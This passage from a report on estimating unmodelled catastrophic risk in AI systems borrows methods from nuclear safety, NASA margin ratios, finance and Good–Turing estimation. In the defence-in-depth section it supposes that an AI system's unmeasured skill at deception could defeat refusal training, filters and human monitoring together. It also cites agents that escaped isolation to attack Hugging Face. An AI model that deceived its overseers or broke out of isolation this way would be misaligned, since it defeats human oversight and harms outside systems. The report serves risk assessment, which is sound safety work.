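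The boundary between a missing pathway and a bad model is not always clear. The designers of Castle Bravo left out a reaction, which could count as either. Either term can include such a fault, as long as only one does. A developer can write down each reason for doubt and assign it to the leak, the model-error term or a range that the experts have already widened. If the network has its own node for weak tests, the model-error term must exclude that fault. The 0.10 should also be the whole risk under an unsound model, including unlisted pathways, so the developer should not add a leak to it.

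### A number or an interval

The 0.0279 in the running example looks as precise as a figure based on thousands of accidents. *Imprecise probability* represents weak evidence by a set of probability distributions instead of one, so a belief can have a lower and an upper value. Suppose the developer can say only that the chance of an unsound model is between 0.02 and 0.2, and that the risk in that case is between 0.01 and 0.5. The total risk then lies between 0.018 and 0.116.

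Salako and Muhammad distinguish this from two related uses of a set of distributions. A robust analysis measures how sensitive the result is to the assumptions, using the gap between the highest and lowest answers. A conservative analysis tests only whether the worst answer is acceptable. The running example would fail a conservative analysis, even though its single number is below the threshold.

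An interval shows how much depends on guesswork, but someone still has to choose its ends, and 0.5 is no easier to defend than 0.10. Evidence may also fail to narrow an interval that starts too wide. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges. If the assessor sees even one failure, the worst-case probability that the software will work in future is zero, however many successes they also see.

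A single number is easier than an interval to update and to combine with other estimates. Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probability for their risk models but chose ordinary Bayesian networks, partly because calculations with intervals can be demanding. Tools for imprecise probability are developing, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies them to AI. A developer can also publish both the number and the interval, which shows what further evidence would have to establish. For example, if the risk under an unsound model could be as high as 0.5, the interval's upper end falls below 0.03 only when the chance of an unsound model is below about 2 percent.

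## How do older industries treat incomplete risk models?

AI developers have few accidents to check their risk models against, so they have little basis for choosing a catch-all probability. Nuclear power and spaceflight have used similar models for decades and have had serious accidents to learn from, but the two industries differ in how they treat the risks their models leave out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not assign a number to unrecognised risks and relies on other protections instead. Researchers working with NASA have used past failures to estimate how much risk the models usually miss.

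### Three types of uncertainty in nuclear power

A nuclear risk assessment estimates, among other things, how many times a year a reactor can be expected to suffer damage to its core. The Commission's guidance on the uncertainty in such estimates, written by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, distinguishes three types:

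- *Parameter uncertainty* is about input values, such as how often a pump fails.
- *Model uncertainty* arises when experts disagree about how to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave once they lose cooling.
- *Completeness uncertainty* is about contributors to risk that the model leaves out.

*Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

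In the running example, doubt about the 0.2 chance of getting past the defences is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether two steps of an attack depend on each other is model uncertainty, and doubt about whether the model is missing a fourth pathway is completeness uncertainty.

Nuclear analysts have routine methods for the first two types. They represent uncertain inputs with probability distributions, as SaferAI did, and compare the mean result with the regulator's limit. Where experts disagree about the model, analysts repeat the calculation with other credible assumptions to see whether the decision changes. They can also adopt a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used, but no such model exists yet for AI risk.

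Completeness uncertainty is harder to handle, and the guidance divides it into recognised and unrecognised omissions. A plant's owner may know that its model leaves out earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts may also know about the effects of ageing equipment or poor management but have no agreed method for including them. In AI, a dangerous capability that has a name but no test is a recognised omission.

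### Screening out recognised omissions

Suppose a plant's owner asks to change how the plant operates, but the plant's risk model lacks something relevant to the request. The owner can narrow the request so that the gap no longer matters, extend the model, or show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. The last option is called *screening*.

Analysts can screen out some hazards without a calculation, such as an avalanche at a plant in the middle of a desert. But they may not screen out a hazard merely because the plant meets its design rules. Drouin and colleagues explain that a calculation might still show the hazard is too large to ignore.

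When analysts do need a calculation, they can start with a *bounding analysis*, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible frequency. For example, they might assume that every fire in a particular room destroys all the equipment there and that the sprinklers never work. If the resulting risk is still negligible, they can leave these fires out of the model. If it isn't, they replace the extreme assumptions with merely cautious ones, and then with realistic ones if necessary.

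The guidance gives examples of what counts as negligible. Analysts can drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years. They can drop a more frequent event, up to once in 10 million years, only if its frequency is also below 1 percent of the core damage frequency from the plant's internal events and it cannot damage the core directly or let radioactive material bypass the containment. They also have to consider the total for everything they drop, because many small omissions can add up to a large one.

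A bounding analysis would seldom let an AI developer dismiss a named but untested capability. In the illustrative catch-all built from stages, the ranges had upper values of 0.8 for misuse and 0.3 for harm. If the developer assumes that the capability exists, the bound is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, eight times the risk threshold of 0.03. Bounding would work better for a system with no way to cause the harm, such as one on an isolated computer. But the isolation would have to be real, unlike that of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

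### Defence in depth

Analysts can screen only the risks they have identified. Drouin and colleagues write that unknown failure mechanisms "cannot be addressed analytically", whether or not the analysis uses probabilities. The Commission therefore applies five principles to decisions that draw on risk assessments, and a low calculated risk satisfies only one of them. Another requires compliance with existing regulations. The Commission uses the other three, defence in depth, safety margins and performance monitoring, to address risks that an assessment has unknowingly left out.

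*Defence in depth* means using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. In a typical reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the core and a containment building surrounds the vessel. The building can hold back radioactive material even if the core melts for a reason that isn't in any fault tree. Safety margins also help against unforeseen causes, because a pipe built for twice the expected pressure can survive some unpredicted surges. Monitoring is meant to reveal unexpected deterioration early enough to correct it.

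Defence in depth can fail when one cause defeats several layers. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, so several reactors lost their cooling. Three independent layers that each fail with a probability of 0.1 would all fail with a probability of only 0.001, but a 0.01 chance of an event that defeats them together raises this to about 0.011. If an AI developer relies on training the system to refuse harmful requests, on a filter and on human monitoring, the system's unmeasured skill at deception could weaken all three.

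The Commission could instead add a fixed catch-all to every plant's calculated risk. The guidance doesn't propose this, and its stated reason is that there is no mechanism to analyse. Adding the same number for every plant would also have the same effect as lowering the limit on known risk, and an owner couldn't use it to decide what to strengthen. Unlike a containment building, a larger number in a risk model reduces the harm from an unforeseen accident only if it changes a decision.

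Under the guidance, reviewers demand more as the calculated risk approaches the limit. If the mean is about a tenth of the limit or less, they usually need only a brief justification. If it is close to the limit, they expect extra protective measures and will probably audit the model. If it is well above the limit, they typically reject the request unless the change makes the plant safer overall.

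If a plant's calculated risk is a tenth of the limit, the remainder could be nine times the known risk and the plant would still meet the limit. This gap can serve as an allowance for omissions, although the guidance does not describe it as one. The system in the running example has much less room, because its known risk is already two-thirds of the threshold.

### What the Shuttle's risk models missed

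NASA engineers routinely add reserves to estimates of cost, schedule and mass, but traditionally they have not had to add one to a calculated accident probability. The agency's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticised this in 2014, warning that the actual risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used historical data to work out how large the reserve should be. Their most detailed case is the Space Shuttle, which lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. Earlier researchers had used a risk model built after the second accident to recalculate the risk at each launch, given the Shuttle's design at the time. They put the probability of losing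 the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12.

Benjamin then estimated the risk that an equally detailed model would have shown without the lessons of the two accidents. For the scenarios that caused them, a solid rocket motor failure and a debris strike during ascent, he substituted the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned after NASA's improvements. Just before the 25th flight, in which Challenger was destroyed, the total risk was about 5 times this known risk. Before the 87th flight, it was about 3 times.

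Predictions made early in the programme were often much worse. In 1982, a consultancy used engineering judgement to put the probability of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The later estimate for the first flight was roughly 80 to 800 times higher. A 1983 study that made more use of failure data gave 1 in 35, which was within a factor of 3 of the later estimate. The factor of 5 therefore describes how far a very good risk model would have underestimated the risk, and a rougher model would need a larger margin. The recalculated total may also be too low, since it cannot include a flaw that never showed up in 30 years of flying.

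In a longer version of the paper, Benjamin and colleagues explain that engineers knew before the accidents that the rubber seals in the motors could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the spacecraft. The engineers had underestimated the danger, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. NASA's margin therefore covers pathways with badly wrong probabilities as well as missing ones, so a developer who uses it should reduce or leave out the leak and model-error terms.

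The recalculation also shows that a change to a system can raise the remainder. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the external tank. More foam then broke off and hit the spacecraft, which increased the total risk by about 80 percent.

### Rockets and reactors

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough that their failure rate can be calculated directly from launch records. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. For 19 launch systems introduced in that period, about 28 percent of the first few launches failed, compared with a long-term average of about 7 percent.

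The table shows Benjamin and colleagues' results for individual systems. The *margin ratio* is the remainder divided by the known risk, so it is 1 less than the ratio of total to known risk.

| System | Total risk ÷ known risk | Margin ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, before the 25th flight | 5 | 4 |
| Shuttle, before the 87th flight | 3 | 2 |
| Molniya/Soyuz, early flights | 10 | 9 |
| Atlas, early flights | 3 | 2 |
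| Delta, early flights | 1 | 0 |
| Nuclear reactors, compared with a 1975 prediction | 4 to 10 | 3 to 9 |

Molniya and Soyuz are closely related Soviet rockets that engineers developed under extreme time pressure. By contrast, Delta's designers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, which exposed many of the flaws that Delta would otherwise have had.

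These figures are less reliable than the Shuttle's. Nobody had made a probabilistic risk assessment of the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the pattern of failures. They also note that the initial failure rate depends on the method used to calculate it. They counted the flights it took to reach ten failures, which for Atlas was 19, and so put its initial rate at 10/19, or 0.53.

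The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Three occurred worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. The study did not account for poor instruments misleading operators, as they did at Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl resulted from human actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover.

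Three accidents are too few to estimate the factor precisely. If the prediction had been right, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more would still have been about 4 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.8 to 12. The upper figure of 10 in the table counts only the first 4,000 reactor-years, which contained two of the accidents. Stopping the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher. The count of three treats Fukushima as one event, although three reactor cores melted there.

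Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the remainder is commonly four or five times the known risk. This slightly overstates their results, in which the *total* is mostly four or five times the known risk, so the remainder is three or four times the known risk.

### How quickly the remainder shrinks

For all the launch systems, Benjamin and colleagues found that total risk fell at about the same rate while the remainder was large. If P₀ is the initial probability of failure and n is the number of flights, then:

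P = P₀ × e^(−0.018n)

The risk halves after about 39 flights, when 0.018n reaches 0.693. The proposed explanation for the similar rates is a common policy. Whenever a failure revealed an unexpected flaw, engineers found the cause and removed it before continuing.

Known risks fell more slowly. According to the fitted curves, they took about 116 flights to halve for the Shuttle and about 770 for Molniya and Soyuz. They may have fallen faster for the Shuttle because it always carried people, which gave NASA a stronger reason to reduce the dangers it already understood.

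After 125 flights, the formula reduces total risk to about a tenth of its initial value. If a rocket's total risk started at ten times its known risk, it would by then be close to the known risk. This is roughly where Benjamin and colleagues stop recommending a margin.

### NASA's table of margin ratios

They turned these results into guidelines for systems that have not yet flown. The table below summarizes their conditions. "New technology" includes new combinations of existing technology and designs scaled up beyond anyone's experience.

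| Margin ratio | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, open management, no significantly new technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | Atlas |
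| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and open management | The Shuttle, if managers had put safety first |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure and new technology, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | The Shuttle; some support from reactors and human error |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology well beyond experience | Molniya/Soyuz |

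The Atlas row above omits the condition about technology because the original wording is doubtful. The original describes rushed development and hierarchical management, "but" a design that "does involve" significantly new technology. The "but" makes sense only if the design does *not* involve new technology, so a "not" is probably missing. As printed in the original, the row differs from the row for a ratio of 4 mainly in time pressure.

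The row for Delta does not match the data either. Delta's total risk was about equal to its known risk, which gives a margin ratio of 0, but the guideline recommends about 1. This may be deliberate caution for new systems, but the paper does not explain it. The second row with a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical Shuttle programme, so its value is a judgement about what better management would have achieved.

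Four launch programmes are also too few to separate the effects of so many conditions. Molniya and Soyuz had both extreme time pressure and unfamiliar technology, so nobody can tell from their record how much each contributed. The evidence from human error is more of an analogy, because it comes from a method for assessing operators that multiplies the probability of a mistake by up to five when time is constantly short.

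The data are good evidence that the actual risk of new and complex systems tends to be several times the modeled risk, but much weaker evidence for choosing a multiplier of 2 instead of 4 in a particular case.

In the running example, the known risk is 0.0199. A margin ratio of 1 gives a total risk of 0.040, and a ratio of 4 gives 0.099, both above the threshold of 0.03. The system would pass only with a ratio below about 0.5, which is lower than any NASA suggests for a new system.

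### Why a ratio?

Benjamin and colleagues recommend a ratio instead of a fixed amount because many safety improvements made to reduce known risks also reduce unknown ones. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, and these inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Better control-room displays introduced after Three Mile Island helped operators with many kinds of accident.

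They acknowledge that this does not hold for a narrow fix aimed at a single scenario. If an AI developer's safeguards cut the known risk from 0.0199 to 0.0001, setting unknown risk at 4 times known risk lowers the total from 0.099 to 0.0005, but a fixed leak of 0.01 for unknown risk keeps the total above 0.01. Whether the ratio or the fixed leak is better again depends on whether the safeguards are narrow or general.

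A ratio also rewards careless modelling. If the developer forgets the third pathway, which has a probability of 0.004, the known risk falls to 0.016. With a ratio of 4, the total falls from 0.099 to 0.080, so the margin shrinks even though the list is less complete. A reviewer should therefore check how thorough the search for pathways was before setting the ratio.

The *System Safety Handbook* (NASA, 2014) makes the acquirer, the organisation that orders a system, responsible for the margin for unknown risk, rather than the provider that builds the system. The acquirer also sets a separate requirement for known risk. If the threshold for total risk is 0.03 and unknown risk is assumed to be 4 times known risk, that requirement would be 0.03/5 = 0.006. An AI developer usually builds a system on its own initiative, so it has no acquirer, but a regulator could take on that role.

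### Subtracting the known from the total

Another approach starts from a belief about the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add an event called "unknown failure causes" to a fault tree through an OR gate. Let P_K be the probability of failure from known causes, P_U the probability from unknown causes and P_T the total. The added event works like a leak term, so if the two groups of causes are independent, the OR formula gives:

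1 − P_T = (1 − P_K) × (1 − P_U)

Solving for P_U gives:

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the known risk has a mean of 0.1 and the total risk has a mean of 0.3. Putting these means into the formula gives 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. They get 0.23 because they simulate the full probability distributions with 10,000 trials.

The simulation assumes that the uncertainties about P_K and P_U are completely correlated, which is compatible with independent failures. A badly run organisation may have more failures of every kind, so an analyst who learns that P_K is high should expect P_U to be high too. But once the analyst knows both probabilities, a failure from one group of causes need not make a failure from the other more likely.

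If the AI developer in the running example believes that the total risk is 0.06, the remainder is (0.06 − 0.0199)/(1 − 0.0199) = 0.041, or about twice the known risk. The remainder is sensitive to that belief, and raising the total to 0.07 raises the remainder to 0.051. The assumption of independence has little effect with probabilities this small.

A total below 0.0199 would produce a negative remainder, which is impossible. The developer's general belief and its risk model would then contradict each other, and at least one of them would have to change.

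The developer can make its decision by comparing 0.06 with the threshold directly, without the subtraction. The formula becomes useful when something changes. For example, if a narrow filter reduces the known risk to 0.0001 and leaves the remainder at 0.041, the total is still about 0.041. Everett and Dezfuli also attach unknown causes to individual subsystems, which can show engineers where to look for undiscovered faults. And they can lower P_U after a series of successful flights, which would have little effect on a standard risk assessment.

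### How complete is the analysis?

An expert's belief about the total should also respond to the result of the risk assessment. To connect them, Everett and Dezfuli define a *completeness factor*, the share of the total risk that the analysis has identified:

C = P_K / P_T

Their example uses a distribution for C with a mean of 0.3. The completeness factor is another way to express a margin ratio. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, and a factor of 0.2 to a ratio of 4.

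Suppose that before the analysis, the developer believed the total risk was about 0.06 and expected the analysis to find about 30 percent of it, or about 0.018. The actual result of 0.0199 is close to that, so the developer can keep its estimate of the total. If the analysis had found 0.05, either it was unusually complete or the total was higher than the developer thought. The developer would then revise both estimates, making the larger change to the one it was less confident about.

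Everett and Dezfuli calculate this update by drawing 100 values from the distribution for known risk and treating them as if they were separate observations. This is a weakness because drawing 1,000 values would make the evidence look stronger without adding any information about the system.

The method also needs a source for the original belief. Everett and Dezfuli argue that engineers usually have one, because most new systems resemble older ones. For example, launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 flights, so a new design is unlikely to do better than one in 500. A developer without such a belief can still have good reason, such as a recent discovery, to think its list of pathways is incomplete, even if it can't say whether the total risk is 0.03 or 0.3. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they say that someone without an original belief would have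 no grounds even for suspecting unknown causes.

### Can AI developers borrow NASA's margins?

Several of NASA's conditions seem to describe the most capable AI systems. The technology is new, developers scale it beyond previous experience, and they compete to release it quickly. Read literally, the table would give many of these systems a ratio of at least 4. But the ratios come from rockets, and four differences make them hard to apply to AI.

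AI has no comparable accident record, so a developer cannot calculate the ratio of total to known risk for AI itself. Benjamin and colleagues needed ten failures to estimate a rocket's initial failure rate, but developers cannot wait for ten AI-enabled epidemics to make a similar estimate. AI misuse is also harder to count than failed launches, because a criminal who gets help from an AI system may go unnoticed.

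A flight works as a unit because it exposes the complete rocket to nearly all its dangers, but it is also unclear what the equivalent would be for an AI system. The table allows a margin of 0 after 125 uses of a system. If every chatbot conversation counted as a use, a popular chatbot would qualify almost immediately, even though hardly any of those conversations would involve an attempt to cause serious harm. If only a whole year of public use counted, no AI system would ever qualify.

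Developers replace AI systems within months, so they have little time to find and remove hidden flaws. This matters less when a new system inherits its predecessor's corrections, as the Delta rocket did from the Thor missile. Some corrections, such as better monitoring, carry over between AI systems, but the older system's record is weak evidence about its successor's new skills.

There is also no settled reference class, the group of past cases that a new case most resembles. Someone who compares an AI system with Delta would choose a ratio of 1, which would make the total in the running example 0.040. Someone who compares it with Molniya and Soyuz might choose 9, which would make the total 0.199. A developer might also compare its system with ordinary software, new medicines or its own previous AI systems, and NASA's data cannot show which comparison is right.

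The last difference is that attackers adapt. Engineers who fix a foam problem on a spacecraft have no opponent looking for another way to damage it, but a criminal whose route is blocked may switch to one that the risk model does not list. Suppose the known risk and the remainder are both 0.0199. The developer reduces the first pathway from 0.010 to 0.001, and some attackers move to unlisted routes, which adds 0.004 to the remainder. The known risk is now 0.011 and the remainder is 0.0239, so the margin ratio has risen from 1 to about 2.2. The total has still fallen, but by less than it would have if the ratio had stayed constant.

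These differences do not justify a ratio of 0, which would assume that AI risk models miss nothing. The experience of other industries makes that implausible. Developers can also start collecting their own evidence by publishing a list of pathways before release and then recording which serious incidents followed a listed pathway. If 20 incidents did and 30 did not, the ratio of unlisted to listed incidents would be 1.5. The ratio might be quite different for the rare catastrophes that matter most.

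### Banks and insurers

Financial regulators have long required banks to allow for errors in their risk models. A bank's *value at risk* is the loss that its trading portfolio should exceed only, for example, 1 percent of the time. Under international rules agreed in 1996, banks that used their own models had to hold capital of at least three times their average ten-day value at risk. The multiplier rose towards four if daily losses exceeded the model's prediction too often. Later rules use a different measure of risk and a smaller multiplier. AI developers could not copy this automatic adjustment for catastrophic harm, because it relies on frequent data. A bank can check its model against about 250 trading days a year, and catastrophic harm provides no comparable record.

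British regulators also require banks to identify "risks not in VaR", meaning risks that the value-at-risk model leaves out or captures poorly. A bank estimates the loss from each one, often by imagining severe market conditions, and holds extra capital against it. As with recognised omissions in nuclear power, someone has to identify a risk before the bank can estimate the loss from it.

Insurers have to allow for claims unlike any they have seen. Under European rules, the money they set aside for future claims has to reflect the average over all possible outcomes, so they add a loading for "events not in data". Suppose an insurer's claims have averaged $10 million a year, and it believes that a kind of disaster missing from its records would cost $400 million and happen in one year out of 200. The average becomes 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 400 = $11.95 million, a loading of about 20 percent.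 If the disaster happened once in 50 years, the loading would be 78 percent. The chance of seeing no such disaster in 20 years is 0.90 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so 20 years of records without one would do little to help the insurer choose between the two rates.

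## What do measured skills reveal about unmeasured ones?

AI testers often find many kinds of dangerous behaviour, some repeatedly and others only once. By counting the rare findings, they can estimate how likely the next finding is to be new. They also have scores on dozens of benchmarks. Because these scores tend to rise together, testers can use them to predict how well a model will do at a skill nobody has tested.

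### Counting what appears once

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that grew out of his codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation is of a kind not seen before. If n observations include f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, then:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

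Suppose a red team, a group of testers who try to make an AI system misbehave, records 200 findings and sorts them into kinds. If twelve kinds appear exactly once, the probability that the next finding will be of a new kind is about 12/200 = 0.06.

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 findings at random and checking whether the other 199 include one of the same kind. If they don't, the removed finding would have been new had it come last. This is true of 12 of the 200.

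The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a finding is of kind i. Kind i is absent from all n findings with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, in which case it adds pᵢ to the missing mass, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all kinds. The probability that kind i appears exactly once is n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected value of f₁/n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. As an appendix to *Forking* (2026) notes, this is the expected missing mass after n − 1 findings. With 200 findings, the difference between the expected missing mass after n − 1 findings and after n is negligible. The tester can therefore use f₁/n to estimate the missing mass without knowing any of the probabilities or how many kinds exist.

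The estimate is still uncertain. If another eight kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.11. The error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about four times as many findings.

The missing mass is also different from the number of unseen kinds. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample from his vocabulary and estimated in 1976 that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them. The missing mass can be small even when there are many unseen kinds. For example, if there are a thousand unseen kinds and each has a one in a million chance of coming next, the missing mass is 0.001.

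### What the count assumes

The estimate applies only while the source of the findings stays the same, and a new AI system is a new source. It may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, and the red team's 12 rare findings provide no evidence about those.

The observations must also be comparable, independent draws, but red teams usually search selectively. Suppose 100 of the 200 findings came from testers who were deliberately reproducing well-known problems. If the same 12 kinds each appear once among the other 100, using only those 100 doubles the estimate to 0.12. A team that avoids known problems makes the estimate too high, because it finds new kinds more often than ordinary users would.

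Testers also have to agree on what counts as the same kind. If they treat every finding as unique, all 200 kinds appear once and the estimate is 1. If they merge the 12 rare kinds into six pairs, no kind appears once and the estimate is 0. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped real data by shared words, with a strict standard for similarity. Nearly every item formed its own group, so the estimate stayed near 1.

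In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found the same problem with wearable sensors. They split 14 activities into 78 categories by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which increased the share of rarely observed categories. When they used still finer categories, about 95 percent of the probability belonged to those with fewer than five observations. They found the same percentage in data on 275 hospital admissions and concluded that the method works across fields, but both figures also depend on how finely they divided the data.

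Even when all three assumptions hold, the count does not measure severity. Suppose each finding has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a particular kind of behaviour. A red team that records 200 findings then has a 98 percent chance of missing that behaviour. If missed, it adds only 0.0001 to the missing mass, whether it is a rude joke or a working design for a pathogen. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each category by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind of behaviour before knowing what it is.

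### Software bugs

Software testing meets these assumptions better than most fields. A fuzzer feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software to make it fail. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual insect, and its species might be the path it takes through the code or the memory error it exposes.

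If a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, none has appeared exactly once, so an estimate based only on vulnerabilities would be zero. Böhme instead counts all species, including harmless ones. The first input to expose a vulnerability would belong to a new species. The *residual risk*, the chance that the next input exposes an undiscovered vulnerability, is therefore at most the missing mass, the chance that the next input belongs to any new species.

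Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because the fuzzer used the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so the inputs were not independent.

A small residual risk per input can matter if there are enough inputs. Google's fuzzing service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day across some 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. At that rate, a residual risk of one in 100 million per input would allow up to 2,000 inputs per project each day that expose an undiscovered vulnerability.

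The estimate also depends on who is searching. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts the claim to attackers whose resources and fuzzers are no better than the tester's. The estimate therefore does not limit what an AI system might find by reasoning about the code.

### Surprises on the road

Developers of automated vehicles face a similar question. Under the safety standard SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), they assess whether the chance of meeting an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour is small enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk rather than prescribing one calculation, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

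Two invented road networks show how much the answer depends on rare events. One has 10 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind once every 10,000 miles. The other has 1,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once every million miles. On both networks, a car meets a hazard about once every 1,000 miles, or 100 times in 100,000 miles.

| After 100,000 miles | 10 common hazards | 1,000 rare hazards |
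|---|---|---|
| Kinds discovered | 10 | 95 |
| Kinds met exactly once | 0 | 90 |
| Chance that the next hazard is new | Almost 0 | About 0.9 |

A developer who fixed every hazard its car met would make the first network almost safe but hardly improve the second. The developer can tell which network the car is on from the number of kinds met once, but still needs just as much testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many rare triggers, finding enough of them before release may cost too much. The same could be true of dangerous capabilities, in which case a developer could fix hundreds of problems without much reducing the remainder.

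### How many theorems does a language model know?

Researchers have also used the method to estimate how much knowledge language models have beyond what has appeared in their answers. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) sent each of nine models the same request for 20 mathematical theorems 30,000 times. They checked the answers against reference sources, merged different names for the same theorem, and estimated how many more theorems would appear if they made 100 times as many requests.

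Predicting that far ahead is difficult. The simplest formula multiplies the numbers of theorems seen once, twice, three times and so on by rising powers of 100, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. A small change in one count can therefore change the prediction a lot. The researchers used a smoothed version that gives less weight to the later terms.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
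|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

The correction can change a ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo listed more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total. If the estimates are right, ranking the two models only by the theorems they listed would put them in the wrong order.

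That condition matters because a model asked for 20 theorems at once will avoid repeating itself, so the 20 are not independent draws. Li, Xin and colleagues also say in summary that models typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge, but for theorems the share was above 50 percent in seven of the nine models. And being able to name a theorem is very different from being able to use it, much as answering questions about biology did not make beginners succeed in the laboratory trial.

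### Automated searches for capabilities

An automated search can produce thousands of findings in much less time than the months a red team may take to collect 200. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model play a scientist who invents tasks for another model or a copy of itself. The scientist model looks at a sample of earlier tasks, proposes a new one with a way to score it, and discards the proposal if it is too similar to an existing task. The model being tested then makes several attempts at each task that is kept.

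With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 clusters, at a cost of about 10 cents per task. People judged 92 percent of the tasks they reviewed to be clear and valid. At the end of the run, about 20 percent of proposals were still new, so the search had not exhausted what GPT-4o could be tested on.

The 20 percent is not the missing mass of GPT-4o's capabilities. The search is directed, because the scientist model receives earlier tasks and instructions to propose something different. GPT-4o also fails some of the 1,330 tasks. Tasks that the scientist model would never generate cannot appear, however long the search runs. A developer could get a count closer to what Good–Turing requires by withholding the earlier tasks from the scientist model and recording repeats instead of discarding them. The estimate would then describe the tasks that the scientist model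 tends to generate.

Real users are a better source for predicting what will happen after release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next session with an AI system produces a failure unlike any seen so far. Developers can define what counts as new. They could, for example, call a failure new if no existing safeguard would have dealt with it, so that the categories depend on what a developer can do about the failures.

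The main contribution of Li, Hays and colleagues is an upper limit on the missing mass that stays valid however often the developer checks it. Without such a limit, a developer who checks after every session and stops at the first good result will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. The method bets against the claim that the missing mass is still at least some value u. In a simplified version, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each session without a new failure multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each new failure multiplies it by u. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is strong evidence against the claim.

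For u = 0.01, this takes about 300 sessions in a row without a new failure. A single new failure reduces the stake by 99 percent, and recovering from it takes more than 460 further sessions. The published algorithm reduces this loss by spreading the stake over smaller bets and later starting points. On records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than the Good–Turing methods the researchers compared it with, including one that makes no allowance for repeated checking.

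Their method can also correct for a directed search if the developer knows how the test sessions differ from real use. But it assumes that real use has a fixed pattern. After release, attackers will look for whatever the developer missed, so the pattern will change.

### The general factor

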